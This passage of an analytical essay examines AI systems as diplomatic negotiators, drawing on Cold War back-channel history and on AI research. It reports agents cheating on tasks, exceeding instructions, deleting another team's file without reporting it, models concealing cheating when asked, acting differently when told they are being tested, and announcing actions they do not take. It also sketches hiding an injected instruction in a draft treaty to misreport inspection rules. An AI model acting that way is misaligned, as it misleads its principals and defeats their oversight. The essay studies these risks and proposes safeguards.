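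The mistake did little harm, because Kennedy settled the crisis through his brother and Dobrynin. It became known only in the late 1980s, when Feklisov began to say that the proposal had been Scali's. Scali disputed this in person at a conference in Moscow in 1989.

Two AI negotiators could produce the same confusion in seconds. They might discuss dozens of possible deals, and each might report the most promising one to its government as the other side's offer. A transcript would show who raised that deal first, but not whether they meant it as an offer. The governments could agree that only signed text counts as a proposal and everything else is exploration. Under that rule, Rusk would have known to treat Scali's unsigned news as an idea.

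Such a rule is useful even if go-betweens seldom make mistakes, because real offers are rare. Suppose a government makes a real offer in 10 percent of conversations, and its go-between reports an offer that nobody made in 5 percent of the others. Of all the offers that the other side hears about, only

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69 percent

are real. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent raises this to 92 percent.

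### A condition that went missing

Intermediaries can also drop an important condition when they pass a message on. On 23 October, two other American journalists, Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett, met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had long carried messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys. Bolshakov reported that both journalists had suggested trading the Jupiters in Turkey for the missiles in Cuba. But the day before, President Kennedy had said that he would negotiate over the Jupiters only after the Soviets had agreed to remove their missiles.

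The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) assumes that Robert Kennedy prompted the journalists and lists several ways the condition could have been lost: Kennedy may not have understood it, the journalists may have garbled it, or Bolshakov may have missed it. When Kennedy described the contacts to his brother that evening, in a conversation the president secretly recorded, he did not mention a trade.

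The article argues that Bolshakov's report probably helped persuade Khrushchev to make his public demand on 27 October, which made that day one of the most dangerous of the crisis. Soviet records published with Fursenko and Naftali's article suggest another cause. In them, the senior Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan told the Cubans that Moscow had not thought about the bases in Turkey until the columnist Walter Lippmann raised the subject. But Mikoyan may have been protecting a secret channel, and he did hide the eventual deal over Turkey from Castro.

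An AI system that summarizes a long exchange for a busy minister could drop "only after" just as easily. A fairly simple remedy is for the system to attach the original words to its summary, but this works only if somebody reads them before acting.

### Proving who sent the message

On the evening of 26 October, Scali met Feklisov again, this time with a message from Rusk that the United States saw real possibilities in the proposal. Feklisov kept asking whether Scali really spoke for the White House. Scali did, but Feklisov had only his word for it. In a KGB report of the conversation, published by the Wilson Center, Scali insists that "the highest authorities" had delegated him.

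Feklisov then asked for UN observers to supervise the withdrawal of American troops from the southern United States. In the American account, Scali would not discuss this because it went beyond his instructions. In the KGB report, Scali said that the president could secretly pledge to withdraw the troops. If the KGB report is right, Scali improvised this offer just after proving his authority to deliver a different message.

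A digital signature would have answered Feklisov's question. The White House would use a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of a message. Anyone with the matching public key could check the code, and changing a single word would make the check fail. The two governments would have to exchange public keys through a channel they both trusted, perhaps their embassies, because otherwise an impostor could supply its own key.

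A digital signature proves only that somebody with the key signed the text. If an AI negotiator holds the key, it can sign a deal that no minister has seen. If the minister holds it, every message has to wait for her. She could instead sign a document in advance, naming the system, the subject and the expiry date, and stating whether the system may accept offers or only make them. Diplomats already carry a paper version, known as full powers. The document should not include the least the government would accept, since the other side would read it. The other side also needs a way to check that the minister hasn't canceled the document.

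However, some of the most useful messages are ones that nobody would sign. In February 1993, the British government received a message that seemed to come from Martin McGuinness, a leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). It said that "the conflict is over" and asked for British advice on how to end it. The message had come through a chain of intermediaries in Northern Ireland and British intelligence. When the press exposed the channel that November, the government published the message and McGuinness denied sending it. Each side then published its own record of the contacts, and the British had to correct errors in theirs. Who wrote the message is still disputed.

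McGuinness could hardly have signed such a statement, even if he had agreed with every word, because a leak might have split the IRA. London might then have received nothing. The disputed message embarrassed both sides and gave each a reason to distrust the other's account, but it may also have encouraged the British to set out their terms for talks. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994.

An AI intermediary could produce a similar message without intent to deceive. If a rebel leader told it that his movement was looking for a way out, it might summarize this as "the conflict is over". Showing the recipient the leader's original words would fix the error, but a leader who insists on being able to deny everything may not let the AI keep a record of them.

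### A messenger whose own government lied to him

Bolshakov caused much greater damage by delivering a message accurately. In the summer and early autumn of 1962, he passed on assurances from Khrushchev that the Soviet Union would not send offensive weapons to Cuba, when it was already preparing to send them. Bolshakov probably did not know this, and Dobrynin later wrote that Moscow had not told him either.

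American spy planes photographed the missiles in mid-October. By then, President Kennedy had publicly assured Americans that the Soviet weapons in Cuba were defensive. In a Soviet cable held in the Wilson Center's archive, Dobrynin reports hearing that the president had believed everything the Soviets told him, had staked his political fate on it, and now felt intentionally deceived.

The lie also ruined the channel. After Bolshakov returned from vacation, Robert Kennedy met him once and promised to arrange a meeting with the president, but never did. On 5 November, the columnist Joseph Alsop described the deception in the Washington Post without naming Bolshakov. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin concluded that Robert Kennedy must have known about the article or even ordered it, because nobody else in Washington knew some of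 the details.

None of the three safeguards would have caught this lie. Khrushchev could have signed the assurance, a stenographer could have taken down every word, and Bolshakov never exceeded his instructions. Kennedy also made a false statement, on 28 October, the day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that in a telephone call with former president Harry Truman, Kennedy said of the Soviet demand to remove the Jupiters, "We rejected that". Kennedy's secret taping system recorded the call. A copy of the tape would have shown Truman exactly what Kennedy had told him, but not that Robert Kennedy had offered the secret deal the night before.

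An honest AI negotiator could be even more useful to a lying government than Bolshakov was. If the government gives the system false information, the system will repeat it as true. The other side could inspect the system's code and logs without finding any sign of deception, because the lie came from the government. A photograph of the missiles exposed Khrushchev's lie, and a government dealing with an AI negotiator would need the same kind of evidence.

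### Two channels at once

In 1971, the United States held two sets of talks with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Gerard Smith led the official delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), while Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, talked secretly with Dobrynin. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, the White House did not tell senior national security officials about the secret talks. In January, Kissinger offered Dobrynin an agreement on anti-missile defenses and a freeze on new land-based missiles.

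In May, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov took Smith on a boat trip near Vienna and, over five hours of talk, described terms very close to Kissinger's. Smith had never heard of them and assumed they were a new Soviet proposal. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the telephone call Kissinger made to Dobrynin on 11 May to complain. Kissinger warned that Nixon would see the approach to Smith as a personal affront. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and asked whether Semenov had made a proposal or Smith had only thought so. Kissinger could not correct Smith because, as he told Dobrynin, "no one knows I have talked with you".

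Kissinger and Dobrynin then agreed on the text of a public announcement, which Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, issued on 20 May. It promised "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons but did not mention missiles on submarines. According to another State Department note, Kissinger and Dobrynin were still arguing about these missiles in February 1972. In late March, Smith cabled Kissinger about a Soviet interpretation of the American position. Kissinger replied that the interpretation was wrong and that the White House wanted the submarine question settled (*Smith's Backchannel re President's Press Conference and SLBMs*, 1972).

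The negotiators were still working out how to count submarines at the Moscow summit that May. The two fleets were very different, so this might have been difficult anyway, but the two channels made it harder. The State Department's own editors say the messages between Smith and Kissinger show "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding". The Soviets sometimes knew more than some American officials did. The National Security Archive lists a document in which Kissinger briefs Dobrynin on what to keep from the American secretary of state.

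A government could easily repeat this mistake with AI. The foreign ministry and the president's office might each run a negotiator with its own mandate, and each could sign its offers with a genuine key. If one system asked for 0.65 of the territory and the other for 0.6, the opponent would accept the second. A shared register of every offer would prevent this, but a president who wants to keep a channel secret from the foreign ministry will not record its offers there. The government could at least tell its opponent which channel prevails when offers conflict. Dobrynin did not need to be told this, and assured Kissinger that "we know who is boss".

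### A deal that neither government had authorized

Paul Nitze, who had served on Smith's delegation, later led the American side in talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. During a walk in the mountains near Geneva in July 1982, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise that exceeded their instructions. Each country would keep 75 launchers for such missiles in Europe. The United States would use its launchers for slow cruise missiles and give up its plan to deploy the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could reach its targets within minutes.

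Nitze reported the package to Washington himself. The Reagan administration refused it because it did not want to give up the Pershing II while the Soviets kept some of their ballistic missiles. Moscow refused it too. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. It is hard to say whether the refusals were a mistake, because in 1987 the two countries agreed to abolish all their missiles of this type.

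Two AI negotiators might also find a deal that lies outside both mandates. If they could sign it, their governments would have to either accept a treaty they did not want or make an embarrassing retreat. A simple program, separate from the model, can prevent this by enforcing a hard limit. If A's mandate sets a minimum of 0.6, for example, the program can block any acceptance of less. It would have more trouble with a sentence such as "we can be flexible about inspections", which contains no number but could still commit A to something.

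A program that blocked every discussion of forbidden terms, though, would have kept the walk-in-the-woods proposal from reaching either capital. The system should be free to report such ideas to its own government, but showing them to the opponent is riskier. If A's negotiator mentions 0.55 as something to explore, B will suspect that A can accept 0.55, and A's later refusal won't entirely remove that suspicion. Nitze took the same risk when he let Kvitsinsky see that an American negotiator would trade away the Pershing II.

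### How often AI agents depart from their instructions

No one has published a count of how often AI agents exceed a diplomatic mandate. The available evidence comes from software and security tasks, and the results vary widely between models. One test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, the highest (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

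The test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. With so few scenarios, the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's measured cheating rate was 4.1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

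These were not diplomatic tasks, and whether an agent deletes a file to finish its work may not predict whether it would invent a concession or promise too much to get a deal. But even a low rate would be a problem in long negotiations. If an agent broke its instructions in 0.8 percent of exchanges, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in 100 exchanges would be about 55 percent.

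Stricter instructions help only partly. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a security company told 22 models not to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The strictest instruction, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. Some models also switched methods, searching the web less and probing the test's own infrastructure more. Because a model may not follow a limit written into its prompt, a government that needs the limit to hold has to enforce it outside the model.

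A government also can't rely on asking its AI negotiator afterwards what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that every model tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat. When the researchers asked about it, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning either. A full transcript of the negotiator's actions is therefore more useful than a debriefing. The institute used another AI system to search such transcripts for violations, though it expects to have missed some.

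A good result may also not carry over to another test or another version of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test, but in September AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier model in the same series made unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models did. The experiment ran without the filters that normally block such attacks. A foreign ministry would have to test its negotiator on negotiations, and again after every update.

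Ordinary users have reported a failure closer to Nitze's. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labeled 43 percent as overeagerness and 2 percent as unauthorized communication. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did as it was told, so the figures don't measure how common such behavior is. They do suggest that when agents go wrong, it is often because they tried to do more than the user wanted.

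### Messages written to manipulate the reader

An AI negotiator has to read what the other side sends, which gives that side a way to influence it. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the opponent's message as text, and it may confuse the two. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a document that the model will read. B could send a 300-page draft treaty with an instruction on page 212 for A's system to describe the inspection rules as unchanged. A's minister would then approve a text that her own negotiator had misreported.

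Human envoys can also be swayed by flattery, bribes and clever arguments, but B has to try these on a real person, who may report the attempt. If B can obtain a copy of A's model, it can privately test thousands of versions of a message on the copy and send only the one that works.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break through models' safeguards. In the one that ended on 27 November, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. If each message in a negotiation were an attack with a 0.3 percent chance of success, independently of the others, there would be a 45 percent chance that at least one of 200 messages succeeded. The contest did not involve treaties, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

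The models that keep to their instructions may not be the ones that resist manipulation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, but Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, according to Faisal. A government might have to choose between a negotiator less likely to exceed its mandate and one harder for the opponent to hijack.

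Signatures don't help against a manipulative message from B, because B really did send it. A transcript would preserve the hidden line, but somebody would have to notice it among thousands of pages. A hard limit of 0.6, enforced by a separate program, would prevent a hijacked system from accepting 0.5, but it wouldn't stop the system from revealing the mandate or misleading its own minister.

A government could reduce both dangers by dividing the work between two models. The first would read B's messages and fill in a fixed form with the share offered, the deadline and the conditions. It would have no access to the mandate and could not send anything. The second would be given the mandate and the form, but not B's messages. B could still manipulate the first model into filling in the form wrongly, so an official would have to compare the form with the original message before A accepted anything.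 The form would also leave out tone and hints, such as the delicate wording of Germany's warning to Russia in 1876.

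## How AI agents signal and bargain in experiments

Researchers have begun to study AI negotiators by having them play against people and each other. Meta's CICERO, presented in 2022, was an early success. It played the board game Diplomacy, in which players make private promises and then submit moves that may break them. Across 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. In early crisis simulations, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

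Newer experiments measure whether AI agents do what they announce, how their opponents react to threats, and whether messages help to keep the peace.

### A crisis game that separates words from actions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

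Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to predict the opponent. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is. In the decision phase, it produces a signal and then an action, which need not match. In the signal, the model states what it intends to do now and what it will do if the opponent takes some further step. It must also explain how its action fits its forecast.

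The models choose their actions from 30 options described in words. Eight are concessions, one returns to the starting positions, 11 apply pressure without nuclear weapons, and ten involve nuclear weapons. Payne gave each option a score, hidden from the models, between −95 (complete surrender) and 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). Both sides act at the same time. The side whose action has the higher score generally gains territory, and it gains more when the gap is larger. A lead of five points in territory wins the game outright.

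Neither side sees the other's signal until both have acted, so a threat about the current turn comes too late to make the opponent back down. Signals can affect only later turns, by building a reputation or warning of what will happen next.

### How far the signals could be trusted

Payne counted an action as matching a signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. The gap between what Claude announced and what it did depended heavily on how far it escalated.

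| Score of Claude's action | Action matched the signal | Action was milder | Action was more aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later. But some of the pattern may come from the measurement. The milder options have scores close together, so a model that announced large military exercises (40) and then launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as having kept its word. The nuclear options' scores are so far apart that a model nearly always has to choose the exact option it announced to count as having done so.

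The table also groups turns by what Claude did, but an opponent needs to know what Claude usually does after a given announcement. In one game Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) and instead threatened to destroy major cities (850). That turn belongs in the bottom row, although the signal the opponent saw was much milder. The bottom row also probably covers a few dozen decisions at most, since Claude rarely escalated that far.

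Bargaining theorists worry that a state with weak resolve will bluff by exaggerating what it will do. Claude's pattern, if real, is the opposite, because when it escalated far it never did less than it had announced. An opponent could have read its signals as a minimum, which makes its threats believable but its assurances worthless. An ultimatum requires the opponent to believe both the threat and the assurance that complying will avert it.

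### What happened after a threat

Payne's models issued 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34. Their success rates were nearly the same (27 and 29 percent), even though GPT-5.2 often failed to follow its threats with matching actions.

Payne concludes that threats provoke opponents more often than they persuade them. But the paper doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. If that rate was 15 percent, threats nearly doubled the chance of de-escalation, but if it was 35 percent, they reduced it. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because models probably threatened most when a crisis was already escalating.

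Nuclear actions had similar results. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include announcements and demonstrations as well as strikes. For actions at or above the level of a tactical strike, the paper gives a de-escalation rate of 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another.

The paper also reports that conflict sped up when both sides were credible. The main evidence is one game in which two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible. They crossed the nuclear threshold on the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly, yet they played all 40 turns without going beyond an announcement that they were considering nuclear weapons. The two games also used different scenarios. Together they suggest that the effect of being believed on the risk of war depends on what the other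 side believes you will do.

GPT-5.2's losses fit this reading. In games without a deadline, its opponents trusted it to pursue its stated aims, which usually included avoiding escalation. They escalated because they believed it, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models.

### Deadlines and accidents

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline and none without one. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six wins coming in the deadline games was about 3 percent. The median score of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

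The games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one scenario, the models read that defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of their leaders and that they had to consider all options. In another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. A cleaner test would put the same models through the same crisis with and without a deadline.

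Three of these games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, on the fourth turn of the scenario about annihilation. The other two resulted from the game's accident rule, which gives any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war, in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below, in the other. The rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities.

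In the second game, GPT-5.2 had truthfully announced the tactical strikes, but Gemini could read the announcement only afterwards. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The accident rule only made actions more extreme, whereas a real malfunction can also stop a missile from launching. The side that had the accident knew about it and could have told its opponent, but no model did. The opponent might not have believed it, because a state that had escalated on purpose would also have claimed it was an accident.

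### Why no model made a concession

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to surrender, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

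The rules of Payne's game offer a simpler explanation. Territory goes to the side that takes the more aggressive action, so conceding loses territory and gains nothing. A model can't propose a division, and it gets no credit for avoiding a war. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no bargaining range, unlike in the earlier dispute between A and B, where both sides did better by settling at 0.6 than by fighting.

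Payne's models did not see the scores, so they may have avoided concessions for reasons unrelated to the scoring. An easy test would be to add a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. The models never had that option, whereas Kennedy gave up the Jupiter missiles because he thought the trade was better than a war.

### Whether messages prevent attacks

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, two models choose at the same time between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends once either attacks. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so each player most wants to be the only attacker, but both prefer peace to mutual attack. Games last at most ten periods, but the players normally don't know this.

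Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, adding a third player, revealing that the game would last ten periods, or letting the players post public messages. Each model played 20 games under each set of rules, for a total of 320. The table shows how many ended in war.

| | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
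| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rules, except when the players knew when the game would end. In those games even Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game, always ended up at war. The models often reasoned backward from the last period. Neither player has a future to protect in period 10, so both attack. That leaves them nothing to protect in period 9 either, and so on back to the beginning. Three quarters of these wars started in the first period.

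People are less consistent. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel found that human players often cooperate early and defect near the end, and that cooperation breaks down sooner as they gain experience. The comparison is loose because their games continued after a defection. Still, a diplomat who expects to build trust over a ten-day summit might be surprised by an AI negotiator that defects early because it has reasoned backward from the last day.

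Messages seem to have prevented about a third of the wars, which fell from 52 in the basic game to 34 in the version with messages. The entire reduction came in the first period, before the models could read each other's messages. That period produced 51 wars in the basic game and 33 in the version with messages. Chupilkin nevertheless credits what the models wrote, which included pledges of restraint, appeals to shared gains and, from GPT-5, a proposed rule that nobody would attack without announcing it one period ahead.

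Those 18 wars were avoided before any messages had been read, so the content of the messages can't explain the difference. Perhaps the prospect of an opponent reading their messages made the models more cooperative. Messages could prevent few wars after the first period, since only one of the 29 basic games that were still peaceful later ended in war.

The version of the game with messages had fewer wars than the basic game, but no fewer peaceful players became victims. Only one side attacked in 27 of its wars, compared with 25 in the basic game. The number of wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7.

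In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter found that threats carrying no penalty deterred human players early in a laboratory game, and that players who had made a threat became more willing to fight. If a language model is also more likely to carry out a threat after writing it, this kind of cheap talk could slightly commit an AI negotiator to acting on its threats. Chupilkin's experiment can't show whether this happens, because almost every game that continued past the opening move also continued to the end.

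### What cheap talk changed in smaller models

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) compared 9,600 pairs of small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that could exchange one-sentence messages before each round of a game with 9,600 pairs that could not. Each pair played ten rounds of one of four games, which ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to a game in which the players' interests coincide. The researchers described each game in six ways, including as a matter of international relations.

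Messages reduced how often players switched to the other action from one round to the next, from an average of 63.8 percent to 18.9 percent. Of 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 became significantly more stable and five became less stable. Players also chose the cooperative action 18 to 23 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and earned more.

Much of the size of the effect comes from two models that switched actions almost every round when there were no messages. Qwen switched 94 percent of the time and Granite 92 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. They alternated even when one action was better whatever the opponent did. Messages ended this pattern. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, improved much less, switching about 35 percent of the time without messages and about 23 percent with them.

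Switching also doesn't measure honesty. A model that promised to cooperate and then exploited its opponent in all ten rounds would count as perfectly stable. An opponent might prefer this model to one that alternates, because it can learn what to expect, but that stability wouldn't make the model's promises credible. Lorè and colleagues also note that human senders in cheap-talk experiments tend to reveal more than theory predicts, though language models may not do the same.

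### Negotiations that both sides can win

In the largest experiment, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then competed in 180,098 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of household goods, and over rental and employment contracts in which both sides could benefit by conceding on one issue in return for gains on another.

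GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions stressed warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's interests) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own). Warm agents reached agreement more often, asked more questions and expressed more gratitude. But when they reached a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents, so their advantage came from reaching more deals. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, but their talks lasted longer, and longer talks were more likely to fail.

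Choosing between a warm and a dominant tone is like choosing between the safe and the bold demand in the first example. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90 percent of the time and averages 0.60 per deal, while a dominant one reaches a deal 70 percent of the time and averages 0.66. If failure means a war worth 0.5 to their government, the dominant agent does slightly better overall, with 0.61 against 0.59. If the war is worth only 0.2, the warm agent does better, with 0.56 against 0.52. A failed chair sale does little harm, so a style that wins a commercial competition may be too tough or too gentle for a crisis, depending on how bad war would be.

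The link between warmth and success may not be causal, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote friendly instructions may have been better at writing instructions. A friendly tone is also cheap talk, which any government can add to its prompt whether or not it intends to keep the agreement. The competition scored agents on the deals they reached, and nobody had to decide later whether to honor a deal.

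### The same model in different experiments

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 appears cautious until time runs out. Two experiments published in August 2026 tested the same model under other conditions and got very different results.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 expert-written scenarios that put different real countries in the main role. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a fictional contest over resources. The model advises a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent without nuclear weapons, and is told that the leadership expects it to win.

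| Experiment | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | At least once in 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | At least once in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | 93–100% of runs, depending on the situation and language |

The rows are not directly comparable because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, and Payne's count includes some threats that rank above a tactical strike. But repetition explains only part of the difference. In Jensen's test, the model that used nuclear weapons most often did so in 1.9 percent of its answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, 45 percent of games would have included it, but 95 percent did.

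Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as the strategic situation. In a version of Touchent's scenario where the model was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 percent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The language had little effect on most of the models that launched almost every time.

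A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the questions about escalation. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. A government that used such a model as its negotiator would not know what the model would do, and so could not tell its opponent.

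### What a simulated crisis can show

Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the question began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model became less willing.

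The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of winning had the largest influence for 17 of the models without it, while civilian casualties had the largest influence for 12 with it. A parliament or an opponent that audited a government's AI negotiator might therefore approve the system and later find that it behaved less gently at the talks.

Calling something a game may have the reverse effect. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic board game, possibly because destroying an imaginary country harms no one. An AI negotiator in a real crisis would have many signs that the country was real, but it could still mistake it for an imaginary one.

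Chupilkin's study included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are much newer than the models in Payne's tournament. But the models made only single judgments, so the study can't show whether newer models still go beyond their signals in a long crisis. Rerunning Payne's games with them would test this directly, and a few hundred games would also allow a fair comparison between scenarios.

Language models are also trained on text about the theories that these experiments are supposed to test. Payne's models wrote about escalation ladders and commitment, and in Chupilkin's game Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction. When a model behaves as Schelling or a game theory textbook predicts, it may be repeating its training data, so its behavior is weak evidence that the theory describes real governments. The source of the behavior matters less for predicting how an AI negotiator will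 act, because the aim is to predict what the model does, such as attacking in the first period, even if it learned to do so from a textbook.

None of these games had a domestic public that could punish a leader for breaking his word. The models in Payne's game were told that allies and the media were watching, but they lost only credibility with their opponent when they abandoned a threat. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about tied hands. Researchers could add a parliament that can remove a leader who backs down, and base the chance of removal on surveys of real voters.

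Researchers could also add human players. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models', and Payne's tournament had no human players. The closest comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. According to Jensen's summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

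A similar comparison would help explain why Payne's models never conceded. If experienced diplomats played under the same rules and also never conceded, the scoring would be the likely cause. If they conceded when they were losing, the cause would more likely be the models themselves.

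## How AI negotiators change the risk of misreading an opponent

Real governments often draw the wrong conclusions from what they see. The bargaining model leaves out these errors, because its states may lie but draw correct conclusions from whatever they see. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained the errors in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) and *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). An AI negotiator could make them more or less likely, both when it writes a government's messages and when it reads the other side's.

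### Jervis on signals and misperception

In the first book, Jervis divided evidence about another state into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, means what both sides agree it means, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that observers believe the other side cannot easily fake, such as an intercepted call between two generals. Indices can mislead too, since generals who know about the wiretap can stage the call.

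Human envoys unintentionally give indices of their government's intentions. An ambassador who hesitates before repeating a threat may reveal that her government is unsure. An AI negotiator gives the opposing state no such evidence, though that state may not lose much. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguish lies from truth only about 54 percent of the time.

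The second book describes how observers misread even honest evidence. They fit new information to what they already believe. Jervis didn't consider this irrational in itself, since a scientist who dropped a theory after every odd result would never learn anything. But a government that expects hostility will tend to find it in ambiguous acts. Observers also mistake accidents for plans and imagine the other government is more unified than it is.

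Two errors on 27 October 1962 threatened to make the Cuban missile crisis worse. An American U-2 spy plane got lost on a flight to the North Pole and entered Soviet airspace. Khrushchev asked Kennedy the next day whether this was a provocation, and pointed out that the Soviets could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Also on the 27th, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate, but Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order themselves.

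AI negotiators create new ways to misread an opponent, because their behavior can change without a decision by the state they represent. If A's system suddenly rejects terms it was discussing last week, B may conclude that A's cabinet has hardened its position, when in fact the model's supplier has updated it.

### Able Archer 1983

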